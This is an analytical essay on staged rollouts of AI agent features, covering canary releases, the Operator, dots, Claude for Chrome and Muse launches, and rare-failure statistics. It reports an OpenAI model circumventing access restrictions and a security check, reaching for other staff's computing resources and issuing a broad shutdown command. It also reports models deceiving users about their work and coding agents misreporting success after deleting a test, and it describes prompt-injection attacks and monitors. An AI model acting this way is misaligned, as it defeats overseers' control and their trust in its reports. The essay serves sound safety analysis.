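# Staged rollouts of AI agent features: what they catch, what they miss, and which safeguards the record supports

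## What is a staged rollout, and what changes when the feature is an AI agent?

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new software feature to a small group of users, watches what happens, and then decides whether to extend it to a larger group, hold it there or withdraw it. The company repeats this process until everyone has the feature or nobody does. Large web companies have released search boxes, chat windows and page layouts this way for years. AI companies now do something similar with agents, products in which an AI model sends email, fills in forms or buys things on a person's behalf. A recent example is dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented in September 2026 as "always-on agents". The method was developed for software that shows pages and stores data, and it is an open question how much of it applies to software that takes actions for users.

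Staged rollouts became easy once programs moved from customers' machines to the maker's servers. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* gives this as the reason internet companies can launch so often, up to 70 times a week in Google's case. The maker can decide, request by request, who gets the new version, and can reverse that decision a minute later. The best-known form is the canary release, which goes first to a small share of users or machines to show whether the change breaks anything. Danilo Sato, in *Canary Release* (2014), traced the name to miners who carried a caged canary underground because gas would kill the bird before it killed them. He noted that companies had already used the practice for some time.

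### One ordinary rollout, step by step

Suppose a webmail company has rewritten its search function. Engineers install the new code on the servers behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without installing new software. For now, the flag is off for everyone.

The company's own staff get the new search first, a practice engineers call dogfooding. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes how, from April 2017, new code went to employees, then to 2 percent of production, then to all of it, over a few hours. Automatic alerts could block a release at the employee stage, and an emergency stop button kept it from going further. Staff tend to tolerate faults, but they know the product and don't search the way strangers do.

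The next stage is shadow running, in which the new version processes copies of real queries but does not act on them. The company compares its results with the old version's, and users see only the old results. Facebook did an early version of this before opening Chat to 70 million people. Ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers and simulated sending messages without showing anything on screen, and engineers fixed the bugs that this "dark launch" revealed. Many rollouts skip this stage, including Facebook's 2017 rollout sequence, which went straight from staff to users.

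Then the company turns the flag on for 1% of users, picked at random. They are the canary, and the users who still have the old version are the control. Engineers compare the two groups through telemetry, the data a product automatically reports to its maker, such as errors, delays, clicks and completed tasks. If the canary receives a share *c* of all requests and fails a share *e* of those, the new version causes *c* × *e* of all requests to fail. In the worked example in Google's *Canarying Releases*, a 5% canary fails 20% of its requests, so 1% of requests to the whole service fail. With a 1% canary the figure would be 0.2%. Keeping the canary small protects users, but it also hides the fault on a chart of the whole service, so Google advises engineers to plot the two versions separately. At a million searches an hour, a 1% canary would handle 10,000 and fail 2,000 of them, which would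 be easy to see on its own chart.

If the gap between canary and control is too wide, the company performs a rollback, a return to the previous version, by switching the flag off. The flag also serves as a kill switch, a mechanism prepared in advance to stop a feature or a running agent quickly.

If the gap is small, the company widens the release to perhaps 5%, then 25%, then half of its users. The early steps rely on crude signals such as crashes and failed requests. Larger groups let the company read noisier signals, including guardrail metrics, which are measurements that must not get worse during a rollout. For search, one example is the time a user waits for results. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen metrics, because noisy ones produce false alarms and operators start to ignore the canary. It also warns against releasing only in quiet hours, since many performance faults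 appear only under heavy load. At 100% the rollout is over, though a careful company keeps the old version ready to restore for a while.

### Is it broken, is it better, what do we not know?

A small first release can serve different purposes, and companies do not always say which one they intend. A canary release checks whether a change is broken. An A/B test is a randomised experiment to find out whether the change is better, in which one group gets the new version, another gets the old, and their measurements are compared. The two methods work so similarly that Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process". Sato preferred to keep them separate, partly because a canary should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test can take days to reach statistical significance.

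Facebook provides an example of the second kind. Its friend-finding page used to show as many faces as would fit on the screen. A test version showed 60% fewer people per page, each with more space and a larger button, and friend requests rose by 70%. Both versions worked, so either would have passed a canary.

A research preview is a limited release for learning what people will use a product for and where it goes wrong. There may be no metric to watch, because nobody knows yet what to measure. OpenAI used the label for Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, and said it expected early user feedback to improve its "accuracy, reliability, and safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. Companies can also have more than one reason to limit a release. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,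 said only Pro subscribers got dots at first because the feature needs a lot of computing power and a limited rollout would show how people actually use it. A small first group is therefore weak evidence that a company is running a safety test.

Some companies attach promises to each stage. Under GitLab's *Support for features in different stages of development*, an experimental feature might lose data or disappear, a beta feature carries a low risk of data loss, and both must stay off until a user or administrator turns them on. GitLab's staff should not move a feature up a stage if a known risk, appearing at the higher stage, would make them declare an incident and push an urgent fix.

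The best-known early use of staging against AI misuse was meant to answer the same kind of question as the preview. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). OpenAI held back the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and published a much smaller version. In May it called its plan "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions with time after each to study the effects. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the process in detail.

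Outside partners supplied some of the evidence. In a Cornell University survey, respondents gave text from the three largest versions of GPT-2 credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the biggest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the final version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, but said it could not be aware of all threats.

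This was a staged rollout only in a loose sense. Each step made a more powerful model available for anyone to download, whereas a canary gives the same version to a larger share of users. People ran the models on their own computers, so OpenAI had no product telemetry and could not roll the models back. This kind of staging fails altogether if a later stage gets out early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose maker first offered it as a hosted service and planned to publish the model later, but the model leaked after 12 days.

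### From an instruction to an outside effect

An agentic feature is a product feature in which an AI model takes actions through tools, with little step-by-step instruction. A tool is ordinary software, such as a mail program's "send" function, that the model can operate by writing a request in an agreed format. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with such tools. NIST limited its inquiry to agents that can affect external state, meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system. A chatbot that recommends a refund makes no such change. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent called a dot notices that a television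 has dropped $300 in price since its owner bought it, and starts the refund request once the owner approves.

Suppose a user tells an agent that handles their inbox, "Answer whatever you can and tidy up the rest." The scaffolding passes this instruction to the model with a list of tools for reading, sending and archiving mail and for checking the calendar. The model requests the unread messages, and the scaffolding fetches them and adds their text to the model's input. One is from a supplier who wants to deliver on Thursday. The model requests the calendar, finds Thursday free, writes a reply that accepts, and calls the "send" tool. The product may then ask the user for approval. OpenAI, for example, lets users of its workspace agents require permission before an agent sends an email or adds a calendar event. If the user has not set that requirement, or approves without reading, the reply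 goes out, the supplier books a van, and the agent moves on to the next message.

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps it takes, including the tool calls and their results. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe it as a loop of perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and point out that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. If the supplier meant Thursday of next week, every later step relies on the wrong date, even if the agent carries out each one correctly.

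An agent that reads mail can also be attacked through it. The model receives the user's instruction and the text of the messages together, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions are the user's. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. The attacker only has to send an email and needs no access to the account. NIST calls the result "agent hijacking" and has found many current agents vulnerable to it. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Prompt injection may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but with an agent that has tools it can lead to stolen data or an irreversible action.

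### Four assumptions behind the ordinary rollout

The search rollout depended on four conditions that engineers rarely need to spell out, and an AI agent can break each of them. Failures must show up as errors, occur at a steady rate, and affect the user who has the feature, and the company must be able to undo them.

A broken search returns an error code or takes too long, and Google considers error codes and delay the best canary metrics for a simple web service. An inbox agent that accepts a meeting on the wrong Thursday generates neither. Its calendar and mail tools both worked, so the telemetry records a completed task. A hijacked agent that forwards private mail may leave an equally clean record. Google concedes in a footnote to its chapter that its calculation "does not cover the impact of incidents, such as a data leak". Measuring users' experience more directly helps somewhat. *Building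 Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes 1% to 5% rollouts of new versions, monitored for customer satisfaction and how often conversations go to a human, as well as errors. Those measures should reveal failures that customers notice, but a customer who believes a wrong answer may well be satisfied.

The steady rate lets a company extrapolate. Google's arithmetic assumes uniform load, and if the new search fails on one query in five today, it will probably fail about as often tomorrow with a hundred times the users. An agent's failures depend on the inbox, the task and the order of events, so they can cluster in cases the canary never covered. Some may also be too rare to appear in a small group. Attackers may wait for a wider release, because a feature with few users is a poor target.

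Comparing the canary with the control makes sense only if a fault in the new version stays with the people who have it. Google already treats this as an approximation in ordinary software, because the canary's response to one request can change the next request, which may go to the control. Agents are often meant to affect people who don't have them. The supplier who booked the van is a bystander, someone who is affected by an agent but does not use it, and belongs to neither group. A rollout to "1%" of users can therefore expose many more people than that 1%. If 10,000 users have the inbox agent and each agent writes to 20 different people, it reaches as many as 200,000 others, few of whom would know where to complain. NIST lists dealings with humans "who are not using the AI agent system directly" as a separate risk to manage.

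Staged rollouts assume that the company can undo a failure, and this may be the assumption that holds least well for agents. If a search feature fails, the company can switch off its flag and the next search will work normally. Conventional software has some exceptions. Sato warns that database changes need special care during a canary release, and Google warns that artificial test traffic on a billing system could end up charging real customers. Actions that are hard to undo are routine for an agent that sends, buys and deletes, and switching off the flag doesn't recall an email it has already sent. In January 2026 NIST was still asking companies about the state of practice in "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of an agent's unwanted actions, which suggests that no standard method existed.

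One response is to rely more on the steps before live use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a canary may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, while an agent that modifies records may need shadow running or human approval. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, recommends running an agent on real cases alongside the existing process, with no outside effects, to find missing data, false escalations and prompt injection problems.

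But a company learns less from shadow running an agent than from shadow running a search function. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes the usual comparison, which gives the old and new versions the same live input and measures how far their outputs diverge. A search ends when the results come back, but the inbox agent's next step depends on how people respond to its last one. In shadow mode, the supplier never receives the agent's reply, so never writes back.

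GitHub's *Safe Rollout* deals with part of this problem for agents that work on code. Teams first let the agent only report, then preview the changes it proposes, then let it make real changes on a disposable target, and finally let it write to the live system. The preview shows what the agent would do, and the disposable target shows whether those changes work when made. This suits a code repository, which is easy to copy. A company can't make a test copy of the supplier its inbox agent writes to, so it can learn some of what it needs to know only by letting the agent send real mail.

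## How have AI companies staged their agents, and what did the early stages catch?

Some failures appear only when an agent sends real mail, so its maker has to choose which users get it first and what else the agent may do. OpenAI has made that choice for three agents since January 2025: Operator, ChatGPT agent and dots. Anthropic did the same for a browser agent, and Meta for an assistant called Muse. The companies' announcements explain who got access and when. It is harder to find out what the early users uncovered, and most of the evidence comes from a few incidents.

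### What do companies ration?

The simplest way to stage a release is to limit the number of users. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a test in which 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list would let Claude click and type in their browsers. More often, companies limit access by price. OpenAI gave Operator and dots first to subscribers of Pro, its most expensive personal plan, which cost $100 a month when dots came out. OpenAI often does this, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, and did so with its coding tool Codex.

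Unlike a canary group picked at random, people who choose to pay $100 a month for an AI assistant may differ a lot from the users who come next. OpenAI told reporters that its Pro users were "really eager early adopters" who had helped make dots more reliable. Such people probably report faults more readily than most and describe them better, but they may also be warier about which accounts they connect.

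Country limits seem to have more to do with law. Operator launched first in the United States, ChatGPT agent was unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland at launch, and dots took two months to reach those places and the UK. Ortiz attributed the dots delay to regulatory approval.

OpenAI has also limited how much each person can use its agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro subscribers could send the agent 400 messages a month and other paying users 40. A cap like this makes sense because the harm an agent can do depends on how many tasks it takes on as well as how many people have it.

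A company could also verify its early users' identities. The launch announcements for Operator, ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome mention no identity check beyond a paid account. Anthropic asked for "trusted testers" whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive, but it did not explain how it would check.

Finally, companies limit what the agent may do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a document on the product's tests and safeguards, lists several such limits. OpenAI switched off the agent's access to ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not use the agent to extract it. It restricted which network requests the agent's command line could make. It also made the agent pause if the user looked away while it was working in an email or banking account. OpenAI said it might revisit each of these three limits later. It also trained the agent to refuse bank transfers.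 Anthropic blocked its browser agent from financial sites altogether, and from adult and pirated content.

Limiting what an agent can do protects outsiders better than limiting how many people can use it. An agent with 1,000 users can still write to many thousands of strangers, while a block on moving money protects strangers as well as users. However, some limits on actions depend on the model's own behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of the actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It refused high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the later of two Operator models.

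The main public steps for these agents were:

| Date | Agent | Who gained access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Operator | Pro subscribers in the US |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Pro subscribers, then Plus and Team |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Enterprise and Education customers |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of Anthropic's costlier plans |
| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome | All Max subscribers |
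| August 2026 | Claude in Chrome (renamed) | All paying subscribers |
| September 2026 | Muse | The public, free of charge |
| September 2026 | Dots | Pro subscribers, among personal accounts |
| November 2026 | Dots | Selected Plus subscribers |
| December 2026 | Dots | Plus subscribers worldwide; Europe added |

### From Operator to dots

OpenAI gave safety as a reason for limiting Operator's release, writing in *Introducing Operator* (2025), "To ensure a safe and iterative rollout, we are starting small." The agent asked for approval before it submitted an order or sent an email, and a second model watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. Test results also gave clear reason to doubt that Operator was ready for everyone. OpenAI reported that the underlying model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use, though it scored 87% on one of two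 web-browsing tests.

Six months later, OpenAI reported one specific lesson from Operator's users. Many had asked Operator for research, which another OpenAI product did better, so the company combined the two in ChatGPT agent. This was a useful result for a research preview, but it concerned what users wanted, and the announcement describes no harm that the preview revealed.

Plus and Team subscribers therefore got a new product, with a command line and direct connections to services such as Gmail, rather than the version Pro subscribers had started with in January. OpenAI acknowledged that with more tools and "broader user reach" the agent's "overall risk profile is higher". Unlike in a canary release, OpenAI changed the agent and enlarged the group at the same time, so the first group's experience carried over only in part.

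The test results were also mixed. In tests of the visual browser, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions planted on web pages in 95% of cases, up from 89% for the later Operator model. When attacks tried to make it pass on private data already in the conversation, it resisted in 78% of cases, slightly below Operator's 80%. When it had to fetch the data first, it resisted in 67% of cases, compared with Operator's 75%. These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors, filters and confirmations that OpenAI put around it, and the company evidently judged the whole system safe enough. In an ordinary rollout, though, engineers who saw a guardrail metric fall from 75% to 67% would normally hold the release until they could explain the drop.

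The pace of the release is consistent with OpenAI managing server load. OpenAI planned to reach Plus and Team subscribers within days of Pro. It then delayed their access until Monday because of "higher-than-expected demand", according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High*. Enterprise and Education customers followed on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes (2025), about three weeks after the launch. A few days may be enough to find out whether the servers can handle the load, but are unlikely to reveal much about rare mistakes or attackers.

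Computing power mattered at least as much for dots. A month before the December expansion, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, Adam Fry, told Fortune that dots were "compute-heavy" and that offering them widely would require a breakthrough in efficiency. When OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers, it said it had made that breakthrough. It also said Pro users had helped it make dots "even more reliable [and] more capable". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that OpenAI had tested dots with selected Plus subscribers in November. That group probably resembled the eventual users more closely than Pro subscribers did, but OpenAI's December announcement doesn't mention any faults found in the test.

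Dots also changed between stages. At the launch, OpenAI's executives stressed that dots would run on a model called GPT-6 Astra, because the company had just scrapped its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this decision the day before the launch, and made it partly because the newer model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI caught this problem before release. By November, OpenAI had begun to route some of the dots' tasks to models that need less computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. This helped make the wider release affordable, but it also means that Pro subscribers' experience in September is only partly evidence about the agent Plus subscribers received.

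The December step also let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords and, for Plus subscribers in the US, pay for purchases, each of which the user must approve. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes further safeguards, including rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI added users, countries and permissions in one step, soon after changing some of the models, so if failures become more common, a comparison with September won't show which change is responsible.

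Business customers may get access without choosing to try the feature. OpenAI describes dots as "enabled by default" on its Enterprise plan. Ortiz gives a slightly different account, in which companies can try dots free until 13 January and OpenAI turns them on by default after that.

### Claude for Chrome and a harder test

Anthropic gave a more specific reason for starting small, and it published numbers. Before the pilot, its staff red-teamed the product, attacking it to find weaknesses, with 123 test cases covering 29 prompt injection scenarios. Without new protections, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email said the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. The new protections stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%. Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental mode in which Claude asks for permission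 less often, so users who kept the normal confirmations had some further protection.

When Anthropic gave the extension to its first 1,000 users, about one attack in nine still worked. The company told users this and advised them not to use the extension on financial, legal or medical sites. It argued that it needed these users despite the risk, because internal testing can't reproduce the range of sites people visit and requests they make.

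In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then it had a different test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each simulated environment. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards, and 1.4% of the time against the newer Claude Opus 4.5 with the new ones. Anthropic wrote that such improvements had "informed our decision" to widen access. This is the clearest public link between a safety measurement and such a decision for any of these agents. Anthropic also wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

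When Anthropic released the extension to all paying subscribers in 2026, it retired the test it had developed for the pilot because no attack on that test still succeeded against its latest models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the replacement, which uses stronger attacks supplied by professional red-teamers. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, succeeded 16.7% of the time. The same model had scored 1.4% in the month Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The test settings differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the difference presumably comes from better attacks.

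The current products do much better on the harder test. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic's help page reports a success rate under 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, from internal testing that combines known attack techniques. I expect these numbers to go out of date in the same way.

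 The next set of attackers will have studied the present defences.

It is less clear what the 1,000 pilot users contributed. Anthropic trains its models against a library of attacks drawn from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. In its three announcements, it doesn't report how many of these attacks came from the pilot or whether any pilot user met a real attack. In November the company wrote that human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks, which suggests that paid experts found many of them. The pilot may have been more useful for learning which permissions people wanted. By 2026 Claude could approve its own actions by default, after a classifier (a model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones) compared each one with the user's request.

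### Does any company publish criteria for widening access?

None of these announcements names a maximum failure rate, a minimum observation period, an event that would stop the expansion, or any other threshold that an outsider could check. OpenAI planned to widen access to Operator "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". Anthropic wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before it released Claude for Chrome more widely. OpenAI expanded dots when it thought the product could scale to the needs of Plus subscribers. GitLab has a more definite rule for when staff may move a feature up a stage.

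OpenAI does have a different kind of published threshold in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. A model crosses it if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the agent as having crossed the threshold and added safeguards. Because the framework deals with catastrophes, OpenAI couldn't use it to decide whether an agent that sometimes emails the wrong person is ready for Plus subscribers.

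Anthropic's experience shows why a company might hesitate to commit to a numerical threshold for expanding access. If it had promised in 2025 to expand only when fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded, Opus 4.5 would have met that condition in November, but about one in six attacks would have succeeded on the later test. A useful criterion would have to specify the maximum success rate, who designs the attacks, and how often they are updated. Even an imperfect criterion is better than none, because without one outsiders can't tell whether a company widened access because the agent had become safer or because it had become cheaper to run. For dots, OpenAI mentioned both reliability and cost, but explained only cost in detail.

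### The model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

The best-documented success of a small first stage happened inside OpenAI. In 2026 the company gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in ways the company's tests before deployment had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access.

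The failures came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. During an internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then published the results. In another case, a security check blocked the model, which then got past it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. A safeguard that approves or rejects one action at a time has trouble catching this, because the problem is the combined result of the steps.

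According to OpenAI, the company caught the behaviour while monitoring staff's use of the model, and withdrew the model before any customer had it. It then turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them. Finally, it built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

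Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored access only for limited internal use, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people used the model, how many incidents there were or what share the monitor caught. The replay was also an imperfect test, since a model may not repeat its earlier behaviour and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. Some of the "low-severity" misses sound more serious than the label. In one, the model tried and failed to get into computing resources belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process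 it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out and did no harm. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its rating, but if it was based on the damage done, it partly reflects luck.

The effects also spread outside the company, even though the stage was small. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that the model had published, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries cite them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 built on them in its own entry. The leaked material was a helpful training method and nobody was worse off, but the withdrawal would have come just as late if the model had published customers' data.

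### Muse, before and after its launch

Meta tested its Muse agent internally before launching it to the public. According to Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Meta's staff had used the agent since early 2026, and giving it their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". The company also used red teaming and a private bug bounty, a scheme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Meta opened the bounty to everyone on launch day, 8 September 2026, with rewards of up to $300,000, so the additional researchers could start looking for flaws only when the public could start using Muse. By mid-November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times.

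The internal stage caught serious security flaws. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to stay separate from other users' machines and from Meta's systems. Shortly before the launch, engineers found flaws that could have broken this separation, according to internal posts and an unnamed source at Meta cited in Koebler (2026), *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. The source said at least one flaw could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive company databases. The matter reached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends on fixes.

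The warning came in time, but it is unclear what Meta did with it. The security work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", according to an internal post by Meta executives. Muse came out less than two weeks after the work began, so some of it may have continued after the launch. Koebler's source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch". That is one person's view, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big release is not unusual. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. Tests can improve a product even if its launch date is fixed, but a staged rollout depends on being able to delay the launch because of what the tests find.

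Meta's staff went on reporting problems after the launch. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, described more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters had reviewed, many of them from a group where employees send feedback to the Muse team. Some employees had received messages that seemed to belong to other people, about childcare they hadn't asked for or products they hadn't ordered. One got two bank balances along with his usual fishing forecast. He had never connected a bank account to Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared he was seeing someone else's money. (Other posts complained that Muse had read private messages, which raises a separate question about consent.)

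Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said it had already dealt with them. It also said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made the information up. Reuters could not establish whether the mix-ups were real or hallucinated. The balances were exact to the cent, which is weak evidence of a real mix-up because a language model can invent a precise number as easily as a round one. The separate virtual machines make an accidental mix-up less likely, although Meta had been repairing that separation only weeks earlier to protect against deliberate break-ins rather than accidents.

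Meta had a reason to stop the rollout at once if Muse was showing people each other's bank balances, but if Muse was inventing the balances, Meta could perhaps correct it while people went on using it. The employee sees the same message in both cases, so someone has to trace where the numbers came from to tell which happened. Meta has not published such an investigation.

Reports from staff are valuable because employees know whom to tell and can describe what they saw. But in November they were using the same product as millions of others, so they were no longer finding problems before the public could. It is also impossible to tell from two dozen posts how often the problem occurred, and the usual measures of success showed no sign of trouble, with about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse coming back every day.

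### A fault that stayed small for 24 days

An incident at Anthropic in 2025 shows how long a fault can last when it affects only a few requests. The problem was in the systems that run the Claude models, including those behind the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and not in a new agent. Users complained in August and early September that Claude's answers had got worse, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes picked a worse response than it should have.

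The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, a share roughly the size of a canary release. It stayed at that level until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers and unintentionally increased it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%. In a planned rollout, the company chooses when to expose more people, but a fault already in the system can spread because of an unrelated change.

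A fault in a small share of requests can also affect a large share of people. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The actual share of misrouted messages changed over time, so this calculation is a simplification. An agent can make dozens of requests to a model during one task, so a fault in 1% of requests can affect many more than 1% of tasks.

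The complaints were confusing because most users still got normal answers and the three bugs overlapped. Anthropic also denied a suspicion that it had weakened the model on purpose. "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," it wrote in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), its technical account of the incident. A server crash sets off an alarm within minutes, but most telemetry records a slightly worse answer as a normal response.

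Anthropic was slow to notice the problems but quick to respond once it had started. It opened an investigation in early September and fixed the first bug on 4 September, according to the notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, shows that the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September. It published the full account five days later. The Decoder reported Anthropic's admission that the problems had gone undetected internally for too long, and some users had been getting worse answers for a month by the time the company fixed the first bug.

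## How much harm can a small release reveal?

Anthropic's routing fault affected about eight in every thousand requests for one model, so engineers who knew what to look for could have found it in a small sample. An agent may also have faults that do serious damage thousands of times less often. It might send a confidential file to the wrong person, for instance, or delete the only copy of someone's accounts. A small first release may not contain a single case. For accidents that happen at a steady rate, a company can work out in advance how likely its canary is to include one. (The calculation doesn't cover attackers, who can change the rate when they choose.)

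### After a clean week

Suppose an inbox agent seriously harms one user in a million each week, and its maker first gives it to 100,000 people for a week. Let *p* be the chance of harm in one user-week, meaning one person using the agent for one week, and let *n* be the number of user-weeks the company observes. A single user-week passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*. If accidents are independent of each other, all *n* user-weeks pass without harm with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one case is therefore

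1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a million and *n* at 100,000, this comes to 9.5%. The company will probably see no cases of the harm, even if it notices every one that occurs. Real monitoring misses some. If the company then releases the agent to 10 million people, about ten of them will suffer the harm every week.

In practice the company doesn't know *p*, but after a clean week it can calculate how high *p* could be before such a week would be surprising. Statisticians usually use a 5% threshold, which means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that if *n* trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

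For the inbox agent, the bound is 3 in 100,000 user-weeks, or 300 cases a week among 10 million users. That isn't a forecast, and the true number may be ten or zero. But the company can't use its clean canary to argue that the number is below 300. Larger canaries do better, though slowly:

| Canary users, for one week | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm | Weekly cases among 10 million users that a clean result can't rule out |
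| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 10 |

Anthropic's pilot of Claude for Chrome started near the top of this table. If it had stayed at 1,000 people for the roughly 13 weeks before Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and none of them had been accidentally harmed, the upper bound on the rate of such harm would have been about one case in 4,300 user-weeks, which is low enough to rule out common accidents but not rare ones.

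The same caution applies to laboratory tests that report no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model never showed a certain unwanted behaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930.

Some agent faults are common enough to appear in a small sample. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. At that rate, a sample of 150 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Somebody still has to compare the agent's report with what it did, because the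 report describes a success.

If the canary produces a case of serious harm, the company learns little about the rate. One case in 100,000 user-weeks is compatible with a rate of about 0.5 to 47 per million user-weeks (a 90% confidence interval). However, engineers can read the trajectory to find out what went wrong, and they may have good reason to stop the rollout without knowing how often the harm would happen again.

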